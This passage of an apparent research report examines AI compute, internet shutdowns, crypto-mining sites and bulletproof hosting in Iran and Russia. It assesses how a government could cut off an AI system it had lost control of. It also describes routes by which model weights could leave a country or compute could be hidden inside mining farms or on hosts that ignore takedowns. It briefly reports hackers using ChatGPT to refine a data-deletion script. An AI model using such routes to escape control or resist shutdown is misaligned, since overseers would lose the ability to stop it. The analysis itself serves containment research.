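The Iranian government had little cash for repairs. In May, Afshin said it would use tax credits, with banks participating, to rebuild four major universities and a medical research institute, according to Iran Daily's *War-damaged universities, Pasteur Institute to be rebuilt via tax credits, official says*. Officials had met to decide how the work at Sharif would proceed.

Sharif had to compete with many other damaged sites. A science ministry official counted 44 and put the losses at more than 33 trillion tomans, which Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) converted to about $1.9 billion. That figure is probably too high by a factor of ten, because it implies about 17,000 tomans to the dollar, and a dollar already cost around 140,000 on the open market at the end of 2025. The total was more likely around $200 million, in which case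 Sharif alone suffered about a quarter of the damage.

By late November, Sharif was starting work at a new energy AI center. Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026) presents it as a step towards closer cooperation between the university and industry. Such a center can run on a few office servers or rented machines, so its launch does not show that the destroyed data center has been rebuilt. No public report shows the data center back in service or identifies the chips that would replace the lost ones.

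Iran may find it harder to obtain the chips than to pay for them. A set of 100 H100s in 13 servers would cost about $3.5 million at the Indian exporter's price, or up to $13 million at the highest price reported in Russia in 2026. Iran can afford either, but it would have to find a seller and a delivery route after a war in which its main trading partner for such goods became a target.

### What survives a strike

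A single attack ended the platform's service from Sharif. The attackers did not need secret intelligence to find the building. When the Fars news agency accused a dissident professor, Ali Sharifi Zarchi, of leaking its coordinates, he replied that the center was marked on Google Maps. The strike took down every web service the university ran, so Sharif, unlike Yandex, apparently had no second site ready to take over.

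The platform's code probably survived, because nearly 100 people had worked on it and programmers normally keep copies on their own computers. It is less certain that the models did. The loss of decades of research data suggests that Sharif did not keep complete backups elsewhere, and the trained weights may have been on the same disks. But a model with 7 billion weights fits on a cheap memory stick, so one careful engineer could have saved a copy. If the Persian models were adaptations of foreign ones, the team could also download the originals and repeat the fine-tuning, provided it still had the training text.

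Sharif's staff survived too, but an airstrike on 22 March had killed Saeed Shamghadri, an electrical engineer at Isfahan University of Technology, and his family. Iran may lose more specialists to emigration than it lost to the bombing. Before the war, Afshin was already offering doctoral students monthly grants of about 15 million tomans, and he stressed the need to stop talented people from leaving. After the strike, Sharifi Zarchi circulated a letter in which student groups warned that "Minds that leave do not return."

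Other hardware in Iran could run what the staff saved. A 70-billion-weight model needs only two H100s, and several commercial data center operators in Tehran could house them. Neither Al Jazeera nor Hearst lists Amirkabir among the universities that were hit. Isfahan's campus was attacked twice and several buildings were damaged, but it is not known whether Panthera survived. The strike therefore interrupted a public service and destroyed scarce chips, but Iran can still run a mid-sized model.

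Iranian hackers did not depend on Sharif either. On 11 April, five days after the strike, a group probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry attacked an American vehicle-tracking service and reportedly used ChatGPT to refine its script for deleting databases, according to Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026). Other Iranian groups have used Google's Gemini to write and debug malware.

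An attack can easily stop a small, concentrated AI program, especially if its operators publicize its location and need imported parts to rebuild. It also gives them a reason to rebuild differently. The UAE, which has far more money than Iran, is rethinking how and where to build its critical infrastructure after Iran's attacks. Iran could divide a few hundred accelerators among universities, companies and military sites, in clusters too small to identify by satellite. That would make training a large model much harder, but every site could run a copy of a finished one.

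## Iran's and Russia's connections to the global internet

Iran and Russia both have far more foreign links than North Korea, which has two. Nearly all of Iran's international traffic passes through one state company, which the government used to cut off almost the whole country twice in 2026. Russia, by contrast, has thousands of networks and many routes abroad, and it stayed online in 2022 when two of the world's largest carriers began disconnecting it.

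### Iran's state gateway

The Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC), which answers to the communications ministry, runs Iran's main gateway to the global internet. Iranian law puts most of the country's network infrastructure under TIC's control, according to Filterwatch, a project that tracks Iranian internet policy. Iranian internet providers must go through TIC to reach foreign networks. The exception is the Institute for Research in Fundamental Sciences (IPM), which set up the country's first internet connection in the 1990s. It still has technically separate links, mainly for universities, but the government censors those too, as Madory (2026) explains in *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting*.

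*The geopolitics behind the routes data travels* (Salamatian, Douzet and colleagues, 2019) compares Iran's network to a tree. A few state networks with foreign links form the trunk. The private providers are the branches, which are well connected to each other but can reach foreign networks only through the trunk. The researchers counted 79 links between Iranian and foreign networks and 643 among Iranian ones, a ratio of about one to eight. The ratio in Turkey was about one to four, and Israel had more foreign links than domestic ones. Iran had no direct link to Saudi Arabia, Bahrain or Kuwait.

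Several foreign carriers connect to TIC, including Russia's state-owned Rostelecom, Azerbaijan's Delta Telecom, and Gulf Bridge International, which runs an undersea cable through the Gulf. Another cable system, the Europe-Persia Express Gateway, runs from Frankfurt through Russia, Azerbaijan and Iran to Oman. The total number of carriers is uncertain. Whisper (2026), a network-security company with a campaigning website about the shutdowns, gives both 38 and 66 as the number before January 2026. It also warns that Iran came to depend on a single cable from Azerbaijan. Its evidence is that the number of BGP paths through Delta Telecom nearly doubled that month, but path counts are a poor guide to traffic or cables.

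### The National Information Network

Iran has spent more than a decade building the National Information Network, a domestic network that works without foreign links. Madory helped map it from inside the country in 2012 and found that Iranian networks were exchanging traffic for addresses that begin with 10, a range that internet standards reserve for private use. Homes and offices around the world use the same range internally, so no network abroad can route data to a particular Iranian machine with such an address.

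A server with only a private address can serve ministries and universities across Iran over the country's domestic network, while foreign scanners cannot see it. An intruder would first have to break into another machine that connects to both the domestic network and the global internet. The designers of Iran's national AI platform planned to reach its users over the domestic network.

### How Iran closes the gateway

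In November 2019 Iran cut itself off from the global internet, partly by withdrawing route announcements. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that about 36 percent of the Iranian address blocks that had been visible abroad disappeared from the routing tables. This method is crude because it disconnects everyone in an address block, including officials. In the shutdowns since June 2025, TIC has left most announcements in place, so foreign networks keep sending data towards Iran, but the gateway drops it unless it belongs to an approved user or service.

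| Start of shutdown | Main method | International traffic | Domestic network |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Routes withdrawn, other traffic blocked | Almost none for about five days | Mostly available |
| June 2025 | Filtering at the gateway | Down about 90 percent | Available |
| 8 January 2026 | Traffic discarded at the gateway | Near zero for about ten days | Failed at first |
| 28 February 2026 | Traffic discarded at the gateway | Under 1 percent of normal at first, then a slow rise until 26 May | Available |

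The January shutdown came during nationwide protests. At 11:42 UTC on 8 January, TIC began to withdraw its routes for IPv6, a newer address format that carries less than 1 percent of traffic into Iran. The main cut began at 16:30 UTC, or 8 p.m. in Tehran, and traffic had almost stopped by 18:45. TIC then disconnected from some of its transit providers, including Rostelecom and Gulf Bridge, and from all the networks it exchanged traffic with for free. About 98 percent of Iran's older IPv4 address space was still visible abroad, according to Madory, so an analyst who looked only at BGP records would have thought Iran was online.

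The government seems to have acted in a hurry. The domestic network and the special SIM cards that had kept favoured users online in 2025 also failed, according to IODA's *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). Landline calls worked only intermittently. A domestic network that can run without foreign links may still fail if the people closing those links make a mistake.

Service began to return on 18 January, and by 27 January it was partly restored but heavily filtered. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) lists ChatGPT and the code-sharing site GitHub among the foreign services that the government then allowed. The second shutdown began within hours of the first American and Israeli airstrikes. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that most traffic stopped at 07:06 UTC on 28 February and some of the rest at 11:47. The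 web-services company Cloudflare (2026) also saw traffic fall to well under 1 percent of its earlier level.

The gateway reopened on 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka had been testing one address in each Iranian block from five cities abroad, and all five sets of results showed about 430 blocks changing state within the same 18 hours. That points to one central decision rather than separate repairs by many operators. BGP records barely changed that day. *Natural disasters and government interference* (Ohlsen, 2026) reports that traffic reached 40 percent of its 2026 peak on the first day and later rose as high as 90 percent of its pre-shutdown level, before settling at about 59 percent.

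Iran can close its gateway quickly, but a long shutdown is expensive. The fact-checking group FactNameh estimated that the shutdown cost Iran's economy about $40 million a day, according to IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026). At that rate, 87 days would have cost about $3.5 billion.

### Who stayed online

Scans of the whole internet found only 10,000 to 11,000 Iranian machines in late March and early April, about 1 percent of the number in January. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka traced the routes to the machines that stayed visible throughout. The largest group, about 2,500 machines, belonged to the core network of the mobile operator MCCI. Another 1,200 belonged to the hosting company HostIran, so at least some rented servers behind the gateway remained reachable from abroad.

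Other networks that appeared to stay online were never behind the gateway. About 98 percent of the observed routes to the cloud company ArvanCloud went through foreign sites. The video company SabaIdea had placed five of its 15 address blocks with a foreign content-delivery network, and TIC could not block those without disrupting that network's other customers. An AI system in Iran could use a similar arrangement for its public address, but the computer running it would still need a working link out of the country.

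Scans can also overcount machines in Iran. After each restoration, the number of visible machines rose to about 3.6 times its level before the shutdowns. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tested 20 of the affected blocks and got identical 46-byte replies from about 93 percent of the addresses, including ones that can't belong to any single device. Equipment at the gateway was producing the replies. IPinfo (2026) counted universities among the networks that held up during the shutdown, but most of the apparent university machines in the scans were false replies of this kind. Anyone scanning for AI servers in Iran would have to filter out millions of these false replies.

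The government chose many of the people who stayed connected. Officials, state media figures and their allies used "white SIM cards" with unfiltered access. On 14 April the government unveiled "Internet Pro", a paid service for approved businesses and professionals. In an earlier pilot of such access at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, applicants proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and signed a pledge not to misuse the connection. The gateway can then let traffic for that address through and discard the rest. In *Iran's Internet Blackout* (2026), Madory found that permitted traffic grew steadily through the spring and was orders of magnitude larger than in the first ten days of the January shutdown.

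This matters more for an AI system than the fall in total traffic, because even one approved line of modest speed could carry a model's weights out of the country within hours. State hackers also kept working. Recorded Future dated the attack on an American vehicle-tracking service to 11 April, six weeks into the shutdown, so the attackers either had approved access or were working from outside Iran.

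### Satellite terminals

The gateway does not control Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Starlink has accepted connections from Iran since 2022 without an Iranian licence, and activists smuggle in the terminals. Iran has complained to the International Telecommunication Union. The union's radio board urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering the system, to have the transmissions stopped, but the board cannot enforce its decisions. Iran has also passed a law that treats use of Starlink as espionage, punishable by death, and has jammed the signal in some cities.

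On 30 September 2026, Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink became widespread, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity. Digital Impact Lab found several versions of the remark on social media (*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, 2026). A power cut would stop far more than Starlink terminals, and terminals with batteries would keep working for a while.

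A Starlink terminal would give an AI system in Iran a connection that the Iranian government could not easily shut down. However, SpaceX, an American company, could disable it.

### Russia's many routes

Several companies connect Russia to the global internet. In early 2022, Rostelecom, the railway telecom company TransTelekom and the mobile operators MTS, MegaFon and VEON each had their own transit through foreign networks. Land cables run west to Finland, the Baltic states and Belarus, south to the Caucasus and Kazakhstan, and east to Mongolia and China. Undersea cables connect Russia's Pacific coast with Japan and its Black Sea coast with Georgia.

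Russian operators also sell transit to neighbouring countries. According to Kentik, VEON and TransTelekom carry traffic for Central Asia and Mongolia, and Rostelecom carries traffic for Iran, Azerbaijan and Belarus. If foreign carriers cut off a large Russian operator, they may therefore also disrupt internet service in other countries.

### The "sovereign internet" system

Russia has so many operators that the state could not easily copy Iran's gateway. Instead, it passed Federal Law No. 90-FZ, usually called the "sovereign internet" law, which took effect in November 2019. The law requires operators to install filtering equipment supplied by the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor. These devices, known in Russia as TSPU, identify the destination and type of service of the traffic passing through them, then forward, slow or drop the data. Roskomnadzor changes the filtering rules remotely,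 without the operator's help.

The law also allows the regulator to take over traffic routing during a threat, and provides for a national domain name system so that Russian sites can be found without foreign directories. One agency controls the many devices in Russian operators' networks that can block traffic.

The first prominent use of such rules was in March 2021, when Roskomnadzor slowed down Twitter, whose short links begin with "t.co". The rule matched any domain name containing those characters, so it also slowed unrelated sites such as microsoft.com.

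Operators also continued their own older blocking alongside the new system, and it varied from one operator to another. *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024) tested more than 59,000 Russian servers that look up website names. In April 2024, TransTelekom and the university network RUNNet blocked the site of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight AI models, while Rostelecom, VEON and MegaFon returned the correct address. The block probably resulted from Russia's ban on Meta's platforms rather than any policy on AI. An engineer could easily have avoided it by using another operator or downloading the same weights from a different site.

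Russia has mostly cut its own connections region by region. In December 2024, during what Roskomnadzor called an exercise, people in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia lost access to many foreign sites and services for about a day. From May 2025, authorities repeatedly switched off mobile internet in many regions, saying Ukrainian drones could use it to navigate. Fixed lines generally kept working. In September 2025 the government introduced a list of approved Russian services that would stay available on phones during these cuts, which resembles Iran's system on a smaller scale. Russia is not publicly known to have closed all its foreign links at once, so its ability to do so is less certain than Iran's.

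### The carriers' withdrawal in March 2022

The best test of what outsiders can do to Russia's internet connections came after it invaded Ukraine. *Runet's Critical Juncture* recounts that Ukraine called for a "digital blockade" and asked ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system, to act against Russia's domains. ICANN refused the request.

Some carriers did leave Russia. The American company Cogent, one of the world's largest transit providers, stopped serving VEON and TransTelekom at 17:05 UTC on 4 March, but Rostelecom and MegaFon were still using it three days later. On 8 March another American carrier, Lumen, announced that it was leaving too. Lumen was Russia's largest international transit provider, and its customers included Rostelecom, TransTelekom and the three main mobile operators, according to Krebs on Security (2022).

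When a carrier withdraws its routes, BGP routers automatically switch to the next-best known path, usually within minutes. Without Cogent, Rostelecom could still use Vodafone, Telecom Italia Sparkle, Arelion and, at first, Lumen, according to Converge Digest's *Kentik*. The network-software company Noction noted that Lumen also continued to serve providers outside Russia that sent traffic into the country. A Russian operator could therefore lose its contract with Lumen and still receive data that had crossed Lumen's network.

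*How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?*, a post from LACNIC, Latin America's internet address registry, compares the carriers' direct links to Russian networks on 1 February and 19 March.

| Carrier | Russian networks gained | Russian networks lost |
|---|---|---|
| Arelion | 6 | 13 |
| Lumen | 2 | 7 |
| Cogent | 0 | 8 |

Arelion lost the most, but LACNIC mentions public statements about limiting service only from Lumen and Cogent, so some of the changes may have been ordinary turnover. The period is also short given that transit contracts typically run for a year, and LACNIC expected some to end quietly later.

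The London Internet Exchange, where networks connect directly to one another, took narrower measures. It told customers it was targeting people tied to the Russian government and did not intend to block Russia from the internet. *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges* (2022) found little damage to Russia's connectivity. It recorded an outage from 12 to 14 March but linked it to wider internet disruptions. These studies count connections and don't give a percentage for any fall in Russia's total traffic, but a loss close to Iran's would have been obvious.

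Western governments had not tried to isolate Russia completely. *Two Months of War* (Kolkman, 2022) reports that the G7 declared access to internet infrastructure exempt from sanctions. The episode therefore shows that a few large carriers cannot cut Russia off by leaving, but not what a coordinated blockade would do. Such a blockade would also need China, Kazakhstan and other neighbours to take part.

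Russian agencies themselves restricted foreign access to some government websites, as *Network Responses to Russia's Invasion of Ukraine in 2022* (Ramesh, Sundara Raman and colleagues, 2023) documents. Of 542 government sites the researchers could reach, 136 blocked visitors from every foreign country in the test, and another 112 accepted only visitors from Russia and Kazakhstan, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes censorship-circumvention software. The sites used several incompatible blocking methods, which suggests that each agency had improvised.

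### Cutting off an AI system in Iran or Russia

The Iranian government could close most of the country's foreign links in a little over two hours if it wanted to isolate an AI system it had lost control of. It would also have to cancel the exceptions, because a system on an approved line or a satellite terminal would still be connected. The Russian government could use its filtering devices to block a particular system's address almost everywhere, but this would depend on thousands of operators having installed the devices properly.

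A government that was misusing an AI system would have no reason to do either, so outsiders would have to work through foreign carriers. Iran's single gateway would help them less than it seems. When TIC dropped several foreign carriers on 8 January, nearly all of Iran's IPv4 routes stayed visible through the others. Outsiders would probably need almost all of TIC's suppliers, including those in Russia, to act together.

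Domestic machines would keep running even if outsiders cut every foreign link. Iran's National Information Network worked through weeks of bombing in 2026, apart from local damage. Russian operators can exchange traffic with each other inside the country, and Russian sites have become less dependent on foreign services since the invasion. *Assessing Network Operator Actions to Enhance Digital Sovereignty and Strengthen Network Resilience* (2023) describes research finding that some Western providers dropped Russian sites in 2022, and that the sites came under pressure at home to move their hosting and domain-name servers back to Russia. Cutting Russia's foreign links would now do less to stop an AI service for Russian users than before the war.

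## Cryptocurrency mining in Iran and Russia

Iran and Russia have both built cryptocurrency mining sites far larger than their known AI clusters. The System Operator of Russia's grid told the state news agency TASS that miners and data centers had about 4 gigawatts of capacity connected to the grid in 2025, most of it for mining. These sites are good evidence that a state under sanctions can find power, buildings and imported machines for large-scale computing, but few of the machines could run an AI model, so the sites are not evidence of AI capacity.

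### What a mining machine does

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a public ledger. A mining machine takes a short summary of the block, changes one number in it and runs the summary twice through a fixed scrambling procedure called SHA-256. If the result is below a target value, the miner adds the block and receives new coins. Otherwise the machine changes the number and tries again. A machine's *hashrate* is the number of tries it makes per second.

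Almost all Bitcoin miners use application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips wired to perform only Bitcoin's hash calculation. An AI model needs vast numbers of multiplications and gigabytes of fast memory for its weights. A Bitcoin ASIC lacks the circuits and memory for this, and nobody can reprogram it, so a gigawatt of these machines counts as zero H100-equivalents.

Some other cryptocurrencies are mined with GPUs. Ethereum, the second-largest, was mined this way until 15 September 2022, when it switched to a method that needs very little computing. George, Han and Salvo (2026) found in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries* that miners moved their GPUs to smaller currencies, which reduced the effect of the switch by about 30 percent. These GPUs could run small AI models, much like the gaming cards in North Korean laboratories. It is unknown how many are in Iran or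 Russia.

### Reusing a mining site for AI

The most valuable part of a mining site is its grid connection. A substation can take years to obtain, and it can power AI servers as well as mining machines. An AI data center can also reuse the land and the shell of the building. It can reuse some of the cooling too, since H100 servers can run on cool, filtered air.

Most of the rest would need replacing:

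- **Networking.** A mining machine exchanges only short messages with its *pool*, a group of miners who share the work and the rewards, and nothing with the machine beside it. A training cluster needs fast links between all its servers.
- **Power density.** A mining farm spreads machines of 3 to 4 kilowatts along open shelves. Four H100 servers put 40 kilowatts into one cabinet, and Nvidia's newest racks draw more than 100 and need liquid cooling.
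- **Reliability.** A miner who loses power loses only the income for those hours, so many farms have no batteries or generators. A training run would lose work at every cut.

These gaps matter less for inference, which doesn't need fast links between servers. A government could probably put a few H100 servers in a mining hall, add batteries and ordinary network equipment, and have them working within weeks.

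Companies elsewhere already convert mining sites for AI. *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) describes a wave of capital moving from Bitcoin mining to AI. *Is AI Ambition Driving Russia's Crypto Mining Pivot?* (Alper) reports that some Russian miners have suggested that new mining centers could also run state AI projects. These miners have an interest in making their industry look useful to the state. There is no public evidence of such a conversion in Russia or Iran.

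### Iran's licensed and unlicensed miners

Iran legalised mining in 2019. Miners need a licence from the industry ministry and must pay more for electricity than ordinary users. The government benefits because mining turns domestic fuel into money that can pay for imports without going through foreign banks. New coins also have no transaction history for investigators to follow, as RUSI's *The Other Bitcoin Boom* explains.

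Subsidized electricity made it more profitable to mine without a license. In May 2021 Iran had 50 licensed centers that drew 209 megawatts, while 85 percent of mining was unlicensed, according to Fortune (2021). If that percentage refers to power, all mining together drew about 1,400 megawatts. The government suspended even licensed mining that month because of blackouts, and the ban lasted until September.

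Later official figures are similar or higher. The head of Tehran Province's electricity distribution company said about 427,000 active machines nationwide were drawing more than 1,400 megawatts, according to WANA, an Iranian news agency. More than 95 percent had no licence, according to *Iran to Intensify Crackdown*. A manager at Tavanir, the state power company, said in 2025 that mining used nearly 2,000 megawatts, about 5 percent of national consumption, Iran International reported.

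Even so, Iran's share of world mining seems to have fallen. The University of Cambridge put it at 3.4 percent in early 2020, and the analytics company Elliptic estimated it at about 4.5 percent. By the end of 2025 Iran was no longer among the top ten countries in Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, so its share was at most 1.6 percent, or about 17 quintillion tries per second. Spread over 427,000 machines, that is 40 trillion each, about a sixth of the speed of a recent model. Either most of Iran's machines are old or often switched off, or their owners hide their location from the pools, or officials overstate the number of machines. Officials have a motive to overstate it, because they can then blame blackouts on illegal miners.

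Iranian critics have long accused the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of the armed forces with large business interests, of running unlicensed mining farms on electricity they do not pay for. This is plausible because the Guards control sites that power-company inspectors cannot freely enter. But Tavanir does not break down its totals by owner, and there is no reliable public figure for the Guards' share.

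Iranian mining shrank during the 2026 war but did not stop. Iran's share of world hashrate fell by about 0.6 percentage points in the second quarter, according to AMBCrypto. The internet shutdown from February to May probably contributed, because machines earn nothing when they cannot reach their mining pool. Combs (2026) reported in *Illegal crypto mining burdening electricity grid, Iranian authorities warn* that by June officials were again complaining about illegal miners and offering rewards for tips. On 2 December parliament approved an article that would make unlicensed miners forfeit their machines and pay two to four times the cost of the energy they used, and could imprison repeat offenders, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (2026).

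### Russia's mining industry

Russia's mining industry is much larger than Iran's and still growing. Russia had 4.66 percent of world hashrate in January 2022, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By the end of 2025 Hashrate Index put its share at 15.5 percent, second to the United States, and AMBCrypto gives 16.9 percent for the second quarter of 2026. Cambridge and Hashrate Index may count differently, but that is unlikely to explain the more than threefold rise between their figures.

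A law that took effect in November 2024 made mining legal for registered businesses in Russia. Individuals may mine without registering if they use no more than 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Trautman (Траутман, 2026) of the Russian rating agency ACRA. Regional bans followed almost at once, and ten regions had full bans in 2025, including republics in the North Caucasus and occupied parts of Ukraine. Buryatia and the Trans-Baikal Territory joined them in 2026, and a partial ban covers Irkutsk. The government has since banned mining across the Moscow region until the end of 2032, according to The Block's *Russian decree bans crypto mining across Moscow region through 2032*. Interfax's *Russian Energy Ministry publishes draft decree banning digital mining in Moscow region* (2026) reported that the region's energy minister had estimated that mining used 1 gigawatt there.

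Estimates of Russia's total mining capacity vary widely. ForkLog's *Russia's Mining Farms Surpass 11 GW in Capacity* (2025) gives an estimate of 136,600 farms with more than 11 gigawatts. The System Operator's figure is 4 gigawatts, but subtracting the 1.7 gigawatts that a deputy energy minister attributed to "useful" data centers would leave about 2.3 gigawatts for mining.

Hashrate offers a check on both. Russia's 160 quintillion tries per second at the end of 2025 would take about 680,000 Antminer S21 Pros, a recent model that makes 234 trillion tries per second. Each draws 3.66 kilowatts, so together they would use 2.5 gigawatts. Older machines would use more power, but the average machine would have to use over four times as much energy per try for the total to reach 11 gigawatts. A total of 2.5 to 4 gigawatts is more likely.

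### BitRiver and the supply of machines

In April 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned BitRiver and ten of its subsidiaries. BitRiver ran large mining centers in Siberia. The Treasury argued that Russian miners were vulnerable to sanctions because they relied on imported equipment. Some foreign customers left BitRiver, but Russia's share of world mining more than tripled over the next four years.

BitRiver is in serious trouble, though the known causes are debts and criminal cases in Russia. In July 2026 a court took its founder, Igor Runets, into custody on a charge of large-scale fraud in supplying mining equipment to companies in the En+ energy group, according to Вести.ru's *Основатель майнинговой компании BitRiver арестован по обвинению в мошенничестве*. By November he was under house arrest and the bank PSB had filed for his bankruptcy over a 773-million-rouble claim, Коммерсантъ's *ПСБ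 подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца* (2026) reported. Some BitRiver affiliates have entered the first stage of bankruptcy, according to EconoTimes' *PSB Says BitRiver Founder Is Liable for a 773 Million-Ruble Claim* (2026).

Chinese companies make most of the world's mining machines, and some of Russia's supply came through BitRiver, which ПРАЙМ's *Банк ПСБ подал заявление о банкротстве основателя BitRiver Игоря Рунца* (2026) describes as an importer of mining machines. China's 2021 ban on mining made many more machines available. George and colleagues found that Chinese exports of mining equipment then rose, though the exports they traced went mainly to the United States. Mining farms also multiplied in south-eastern Siberia after China's ban and later restrictions in Kazakhstan, according to ForkLog's *Russia's energy ministry to sharply raise tariffs for mining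 centres in Siberia*. Machines from China and Kazakhstan probably crossed into Russia, but no published trade figures show how many.

How mining machines reach Iran is even less clear. Chinese investors brought machines for at least one large licensed farm, at Rafsanjan in the south-east. Machines for unlicensed farms probably came through the same Gulf, Turkish and land-border trade as other electronics. Iranian officials have intercepted machines on the road, including 26 in one vehicle in Alborz province, according to Iran International. These seizures show only how the machines moved inside the country.

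Iran and Russia's success in importing mining machines does not mean that they could import AI accelerators in similar numbers. A mining machine costs a few thousand dollars, and its Chinese makers want to sell as many as they can. An eight-chip H100 server costs about a hundred times as much, and Nvidia and the American government try to keep it out of both countries.

### How many accelerators the freed power could run

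Aris reported in May 2026 that Russia had freed 1.5 to 2 gigawatts in Siberia and the Far East by acting against illegal miners, who had been using 2.5 to 3 gigawatts. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of power for the server and cooling, so the freed power could run roughly 1.1 to 1.4 million H100s.

Russian officials have given much lower figures. The Energy Ministry said the bans had cut consumption by about 300 megawatts on average, according to ForkLog's *Mining Ban in Russia Reduces Energy Consumption by 300 MW*. In an interview quoted by Crypto News Navigator, Nikolai Shulginov, a former energy minister, said the bans of early 2025 had freed "only about 400 MW".

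| Estimate of freed power | Basis | H100s it could run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 gigawatts | Aris, who gives no origin for the figure | 1.1 to 1.4 million |
| 400 megawatts | Shulginov | 290,000 |
| 300 megawatts | Energy Ministry | 210,000 |

The lower figures are more credible. Shulginov was admitting that a policy had disappointed, so he had little reason to understate its effect. Russia's hashrate also rose between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, which would be surprising if enforcement had just removed more than a third of the country's mining.

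Even the lowest estimate of Russia's mining power is about 20 times what the country would need to run its seven published clusters and the roughly 8,000 H100s that came from India. Those H100s would draw about 11 megawatts. A single mining center under construction in the northern Komi Republic will have ten times that capacity, according to DL News. Russia's AI computing is therefore limited much more by its shortage of chips than by the power at its mining sites.

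Power can still be the limit in some places. In south-eastern Siberia, mining farms had used so much capacity that new factories and public buildings could not get connections, and ForkLog reports that the shortfall could reach 1.23 gigawatts by 2029. DL News' *Bitcoin mining ban welcomed by power-depleted Russian regions* mentions reports of a 3-gigawatt shortage across southern Siberia. Disconnecting miners does not automatically help AI developers. Irkutsk's regional government said in 2025 that it had no legal means of reassigning a disconnected miner's capacity (irk.today, 2025). Much of the freed power is also scattered among garages and houses, whose lines could not supply a large site.

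Pyzhev (Пыжев, 2026), an economist at the Stolypin Institute, is more optimistic and argues that Siberia's grid as a whole can still supply several data centers of 150 to 200 megawatts each. He models one in Irkutsk that would open near the end of the project's third year. He is promoting the idea, but his claim is consistent with local shortages, because a region can have spare generation and still lack lines to the places that need it. One 150-megawatt site could power more than 100,000 H100s, far more than Russia is known to have.

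Iran has less power to spare, but a modest AI cluster would not need much. A thousand H100s would draw 1.4 megawatts, less than a thousandth of what officials say miners use. Frequent outages would be a bigger problem than the total power needed, so the operator would need generators or priority access to the grid. Getting the chips would again be harder than powering them.

### How investigators found hidden farms

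Illegal mining is the best real-world test of whether anyone can find small computing sites that their owners want to hide. Iranian miners have put machines in homes, schools and mosques, which get cheap or free electricity. CoinGeek reports that some operators used underground tunnels, buried their devices and tapped directly into power lines. In Russia's Komi Republic, investigators accused a man of running more than 80 machines in a warehouse meant for logging equipment and combine harvesters.

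The Iranian authorities have used inspectors, police, informers and spies to find mining machines. Tavanir has offered 1 million tomans for each machine reported, worth only a few dollars at open-market rates. By March 2025 the authorities had seized more than 240,000 machines in three years, according to Iran International's *Iran says 240,000 cryptocurrency mining rigs seized in crackdown*. If none of these were among the 427,000 machines counted later that year, the state had seized little more than a third of the total, even with its own grid data and the power to search buildings.

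The mining sites that Iran missed or found late were large enough to matter for AI. In Tehran Province, 104 illegal farms averaged 14 machines and 32 kilowatts each, slightly more power than the 16-H100 clusters in Parshall's study of grid monitoring. Iran also closed 1,620 farms around January 2021 that had drawn a combined 250 megawatts over 18 months, according to Blockworks' *It's Over 9,000*. Each drew about 150 kilowatts on average, enough to run 110 H100s.

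Mining also continued in China despite a ban, and on a larger scale. China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining fell to zero after the 2021 ban but had recovered to 21 percent by January 2022, which the Cambridge researchers attributed to covert operations. In December 2025, authorities in Xinjiang reportedly shut down another 400,000 machines. These would have drawn more than a gigawatt, so local officials may have known about them and tolerated them.

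An AI cluster would be harder to find in some ways. Miners can often be detected because they steal electricity or pay household rates for industrial use, while a state-backed operator could pay the full bill. Mining also leaves a public trace, because pools can see roughly where their members connect from. A mining farm stops working when its internet link fails, whereas an AI server could keep running and drawing power. During the internet shutdown of June 2025, Iran's electricity demand fell by 2,400 megawatts, which Tavanir attributed to more than 900,000 illegal machines going idle. The war had also closed offices and factories, so the true number of machines was probably lower.

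Legal mining could also hide AI computing. A licensed farm already has a large, steady load and a hot roof, so a few racks of accelerators inside it would be hard to detect from its power use or in thermal satellite images. The smallest installations would not need a mining farm to hide them. Two H100s running a 70-billion-parameter model would use about 2,000 kilowatt-hours a month, which is less than one Antminer S21 Pro mining machine uses and a third of what a Russian household may use for mining without registering.

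## Bulletproof hosting in Russia

*Bulletproof hosting* is server rental by a firm that ignores abuse complaints and takedown requests. Several of the best-known firms are Russian, and their history shows how long a server can stay online against the wishes of other governments. The United States sanctioned three of them in 2025: Zservers, Aeza and Media Land. Police raids in the Netherlands and a court in Moscow have since done more visible damage to such hosts than the sanctions.

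### How the business works

A victim of an ordinary criminal website complains to the company that rents out the server, and the company switches it off. If it does nothing, the victim can complain to the data center that houses the machine, the owner of its internet address, or the transit provider. A bulletproof host sets up its business so that these companies don't know who the customer is or have little reason to act.

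Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes the usual methods of bulletproof hosts. Resellers rent servers from legitimate companies and sublet them, so the data center operator knows only the reseller's name. In the mid-2000s, hosts such as the Russian Business Network kept physical servers in countries with weak cybercrime laws. Newer hosts mostly rent virtual servers, which are slices of a larger machine, from ordinary cloud companies and abandon them when trouble starts. Some also sell *fast-flux* hosting, in which a website's name points to a constantly changing set of addresses. The machines at those addresses only relay traffic, so blocking one does not affect the server behind them.

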